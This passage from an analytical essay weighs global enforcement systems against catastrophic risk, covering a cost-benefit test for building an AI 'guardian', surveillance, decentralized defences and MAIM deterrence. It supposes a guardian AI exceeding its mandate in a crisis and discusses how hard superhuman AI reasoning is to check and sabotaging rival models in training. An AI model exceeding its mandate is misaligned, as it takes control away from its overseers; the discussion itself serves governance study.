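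The guardian's limited mandate might not last either. Legislators who saw it succeed could keep giving it more tasks, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it might exceed its powers, and people would probably approve afterwards if the result was good. The limits of its mandate would also be unclear, since a treaty on AI training touches on energy, trade and defence.

This depends partly on why the reasoning is hard to follow. Some American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept its workings a trade secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use it only with warnings about its limits. Better disclosure or research tools could make such a program understandable, but they would not help if human minds could not follow the reasoning even with full access. Rost expects this of a machine chosen for abilities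 that people lack, but concedes that the problem would be solvable if the obstacle turned out to be ordinary secrecy or poor tools.

Rost argues that standards written for human governments do not condemn everything unusual, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is a reply to the possible objection that a superhuman government is bound to fail them. One of the two ways Rost suggests to reduce the danger is to use several AI systems that check one another. This would help only if separate teams built the systems, since copies with the same training could share a flaw or a secret loyalty.

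Rost also suggests confining the machine to work that people can judge by its results. Catastrophe prevention is hard to judge this way. A decade without an engineered pandemic might mean that the guardian did its job very well, that nobody tried to cause one, or that the guardian spent the time shutting down harmless laboratories. A count of the operations in a training run is much easier to check, because rival experts can repeat it. The argument therefore applies far more strongly to a governing superintelligence like the one Torres proposed than to chips that enforce a fixed limit.

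## Whether a bad guardian is worse than none, and whether the danger can be met without one

A guardian that does only what people can check is easier to control but leaves more of the danger in place. Whether any guardian, human or machine, is worth having depends on how the catastrophes it would prevent compare with the harm it could do in the wrong hands.

### A test for building the system

One simple test is to build the system only if

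*r* > *c* × *b*

Here *r* is the number of percentage points by which the system lowers the chance of catastrophe, *c* is the chance that someone captures it for good, and *b* is how bad that capture would be compared with the catastrophe. Both chances have to cover the same period. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system would cut the risk of catastrophe this century from 10 percent to 2 percent, so that *r* is eight points:

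| Chance of lasting capture | Badness compared with the catastrophe | Expected cost | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal | 5 points | Yes |
| 15% | Equal | 15 points | No |
| 15% | Half as bad | 7.5 points | Yes, narrowly |
| 5% | Twice as bad | 10 points | No |

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about *b*, which depends partly on the catastrophe. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" counts the death of 15 percent of humanity as devastation. Survivors might rebuild after that, so a permanent world tyranny could well be worse. Extinction would be permanent, but people living under a tyranny might one day overthrow it. The same person could therefore accept a system that prevents extinction and reject one that prevents only a smaller disaster.

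Lasting capture matters more than temporary abuse because its harm keeps accumulating. Suppose that a thousand years of tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, and that harm grows in proportion to time. Ten years of tyranny would then be a hundredth as bad. The expected harm from a 50 percent chance of ten years would be 0.5 percent of the catastrophe's harm, while a 5 percent chance of a thousand years would bring it to 5 percent. On these figures, a rule that makes the system's powers expire would prevent more harm than one that halves the number of abuses. But harm may not be proportional to time, since a regime can kill millions in its first decade, and temporary abusers can use their power to make their rule permanent.

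The system might also reduce the risk less than its designers hoped. A captured guardian could neglect its duties or create new dangers. Bostrom suggested that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons to deter states from breaking away, and those weapons could lead to a civil war as destructive as the wars they were meant to prevent. The authority's rulers might suppress useful inventions, such as cheap vaccines, if their makers became a rival source of power. But even a tyrant has good reason to stop a pandemic that could kill him.

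### What the available estimates measure

The most recent large set of estimates comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. On average, they gave an 18 percent chance (95 percent interval: 12.1 to 24.8) that AI-driven centralization of power would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11 percent chance with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the averages were 21 and 12 percent.

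Using the 18 percent as *c* would be a mistake. The experts were judging the world as it is, without a global enforcement system. Their definition of centralization also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and "catastrophic" covered outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion and authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

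The study is more useful as a reminder that someone could seize lasting power even if nobody built the system, so the test should count only the risk the system adds. If the chance of lasting capture were 6 percent without it and 11 percent with it, *c* would be five percentage points. A system that stopped a company from using AI to seize power might make *c* negative.

The experts specialized in AI risks and had no track record as forecasters. Such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Estimates from forecasting tournaments for a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but they use a much higher threshold of about 800 million deaths. There are also no past cases of power centralization from which to calculate a rate.

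Nobody has published a well-founded estimate of how likely a particular enforcement system is to be captured, and Caplan's 5 percent is not one. The test can therefore show which numbers people disagree about but can't yet settle the disagreement.

### Whether surveillance creates the people it is meant to catch

The test also treats the number of dangerous people as fixed. The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could increase it. As monitoring and policing expand, a society may move towards totalitarianism, which radicalizes some of its victims and leaves others indifferent to human life. More people then want to destroy civilization, and the authorities respond with more surveillance.

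In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. The example is fictional, and Ćirković offers no data on how many real people follow a similar path. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire whose motive is radical environmentalism.

How much radicalization matters depends on how many attackers the system stops. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be attackers and the system stops 99 percent of them, so 80 get through. If repression triples the number of attackers, 240 get through, which is still far fewer than the 8,000 who would face no barrier without the system. Repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by more than 100 before more got through than with no system at all. If the system stopped only half of them, anything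 more than a doubling would be enough.

But even a weaker effect could change the conclusion. If the 2 percent risk that remained in the earlier example tripled along with the number of attackers, the system would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 6 percent. The reduction would be four points instead of eight, and a 5 percent chance of capture would outweigh it if capture were as bad as the catastrophe.

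Ćirković would rather reduce the number of dangerous people by opposing totalitarian movements and helping radicalized people abandon violence. He also wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that society can identify the most dangerous ones before anyone invents them. A detailed map could help attackers too, and someone would still have to keep people away from the dangerous technologies. Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

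### Defences that work without a central key

Any protection that needs no central custodian also weakens the case for the system. If better defences alone would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, adding the system to reach 2 percent would remove only three more percentage points, so a 5 percent chance of capture that passed the test before would now fail it.

Defensive technology makes an attack less harmful instead of trying to catch every attacker. Cheap vaccines, good masks and air filters would limit the harm from an engineered pandemic, and well-maintained software would resist a cyberattack. Making these defences affordable matters as much as inventing them, because a vaccine people can't afford won't stop a virus that costs almost nothing to make. Many of these defences are useful even if no attack comes, and some, such as air filters, give a dishonest official little opportunity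 to do harm.

Some people who favour rapid technological progress argue that faster research makes the world safer. Suppose 100 inventions arrive in random order, including one dangerous technology and its antidote. If they arrive one at a time, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If they arrive in batches of ten, the two have a 9 percent chance of coming in the same batch, which raises the chance that the antidote comes no later than the dangerous technology to about 55 percent. If all 100 arrived together, that chance would be 100 percent.

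This assumes that an antidote protects people as soon as someone invents it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December, and most of the world waited longer. A defence may have to reach billions of people before an attacker uses the weapon even once.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. Many viruses still have no cure. Browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, but power grids and water systems can run outdated software for years because their operators cannot easily shut them down to update them, or because the developer has gone out of business.

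Defence therefore suits dangers that spread slowly enough for people to respond, or that general precautions can block. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow from 1,000 people to a billion in about 60 days, so a vaccine that took 100 days to make would come too late. Masks already in people's homes would help from the first day if people knew they needed them. Both could fail against a disease that spread silently for two months.

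### Watchers who watch one another

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, look for ways to monitor dangers without putting one institution in charge. They reject "Big Brother" surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. Letting citizens watch officials in return would restrain abuse but destroy privacy. They prefer an automated network that reveals to people only the information that meets criteria agreed in advance.

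The National Security Agency once experimented with a similar idea. William Binney, then a senior official there, started a programme called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. The people in charge of a system can remove a privacy rule built into its software by replacing the software.

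The most ambitious proposal is a defense against weapons built from molecular machines, which do not exist yet. Many devices around the world would form an "active shield" that detected and responded to attacks. The devices would also watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned. Anyone could inspect the design, and all participating powers would switch on the shield at the same time.

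No single custodian would control the shield, but Peterson and colleagues say it would have an effective monopoly of force. It would therefore function as a global enforcement system, and someone would still have to write its rules. Even before the shield was running, the first country able to build its part might attack while the others were not ready, and fear of this would give each country a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues see "no simple answer" to this problem.

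Decentralization works better against cyberattacks, because the owner of each computer can protect it without controlling anyone else's. Since the 1960s and 1970s, engineers have known how to give each program only the access it needs, so that an intruder who takes over one program cannot take over the whole machine. seL4, a small operating-system core built for security, has withstood a full-scale test attack. The main obstacle is adoption, since most software rests on less secure foundations, and a young company gains more from improving its product than from rebuilding those foundations as long as attackers concentrate on larger targets.

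Peterson and colleagues would also spread advanced AI among many owners with different aims, so that the systems check one another. They compare this to civilization, which has no single goal and lets people with conflicting goals cooperate. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they think "Who should rule?" is the wrong question, because there need not be a single ruler. The plan suits a world in which AI improves gradually and no system gets far ahead, but they agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap by one system is more likely. In that case, they argue, designers able to give the leading AI good goals should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could distribute its abilities instead. Those designers would briefly hold enormous power and would have to choose to give it away.

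### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival states restrain one another directly. Each would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that might let its owner dominate the world or lose control of the AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and could escalate in steps:

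1. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training so that it performs badly.
2. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
3. Missile strikes on those sites.
4. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Each major power could then trigger a crude enforcement system on its own, without agreeing on a common custodian, but weaker countries would have little protection against any of them.

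The nuclear comparison has a weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state that is deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The prize *V* has to be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of striking. If π is 10 percent, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth more than 910. Without any retaliation, it would need to be worth only 10. In a race for highly advanced AI, the winner might become so dominant that the loser could not retaliate at all.

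*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would disable a project before it succeeded, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But rivals would have to notice the project in time, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's supporters admit. Iran is also a mixed precedent, because inspectors lost track of its highly enriched uranium after the 2025 bombing.

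David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, makes the most detailed criticism in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line states must not cross. Abecassis points out that AI is gradually taking over more of this research, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Once a project crossed the line, there might be very little time to act.

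Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

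Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, and that delay is valuable because it gives states time to negotiate inspections. They also note that vague lines can deter. No country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. This suggests they are right, but a power cut is much easier to notice than a breakthrough inside a laboratory.

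If AI projects became well protected against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls that situation dangerously unstable. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, has already called for the United States to start preparing for possible strikes on Chinese data centres (Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). WinFuture, a German technology site, called the idea crazy in its headline (*Irrer Vorschlag*, 2026).

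Deterrence depends on how much each government fears losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes catastrophe from a "safe loss", in which a rival wins but the loser remains safe. A government that expects a safe loss has less reason to race or bomb its rival than one that expects to be conquered, which may risk almost anything. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

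Threats do little against terrorists, who may have no data centres to lose and may not care about punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend limiting terrorists' access to dangerous capabilities through export licences, secure storage of AI models and chips that disable themselves after crossing a forbidden border. Someone would have to issue the licences and control the chips' software, so even this alternative would partly depend on custodians.

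### The attacker whom nobody can deter

The hardest case is a single person able to kill billions before a vaccine or any other defence is ready. Deterrence fails if that person wants to die or expects to stay hidden. Peterson and colleagues concede that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does.

It is unclear whether such a weapon is possible. One candidate is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones and might therefore escape the immune system. Leading researchers have called for a halt to work on them, but Hendrycks and colleagues say they would be very hard to create. As long as an attack requires rare skills or specialized supplies, governments can monitor a few laboratories and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

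Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the risk of such an attack from 10 percent to 2 percent, but with a 5 percent chance of capture as bad as the attack. The net gain would be three percentage points. Suppose also that monitoring only laboratories and DNA orders would cut the risk to 4 percent, with a 1 percent chance of equally bad capture. The net gain would then be five points, so the narrow system is better, even though worldwide surveillance is still better than no system. Surveillance would be better than the narrow system only if the latter left the risk of attack above 6 percent, which could happen if people learned to make the weapon at home from ordinary materials.
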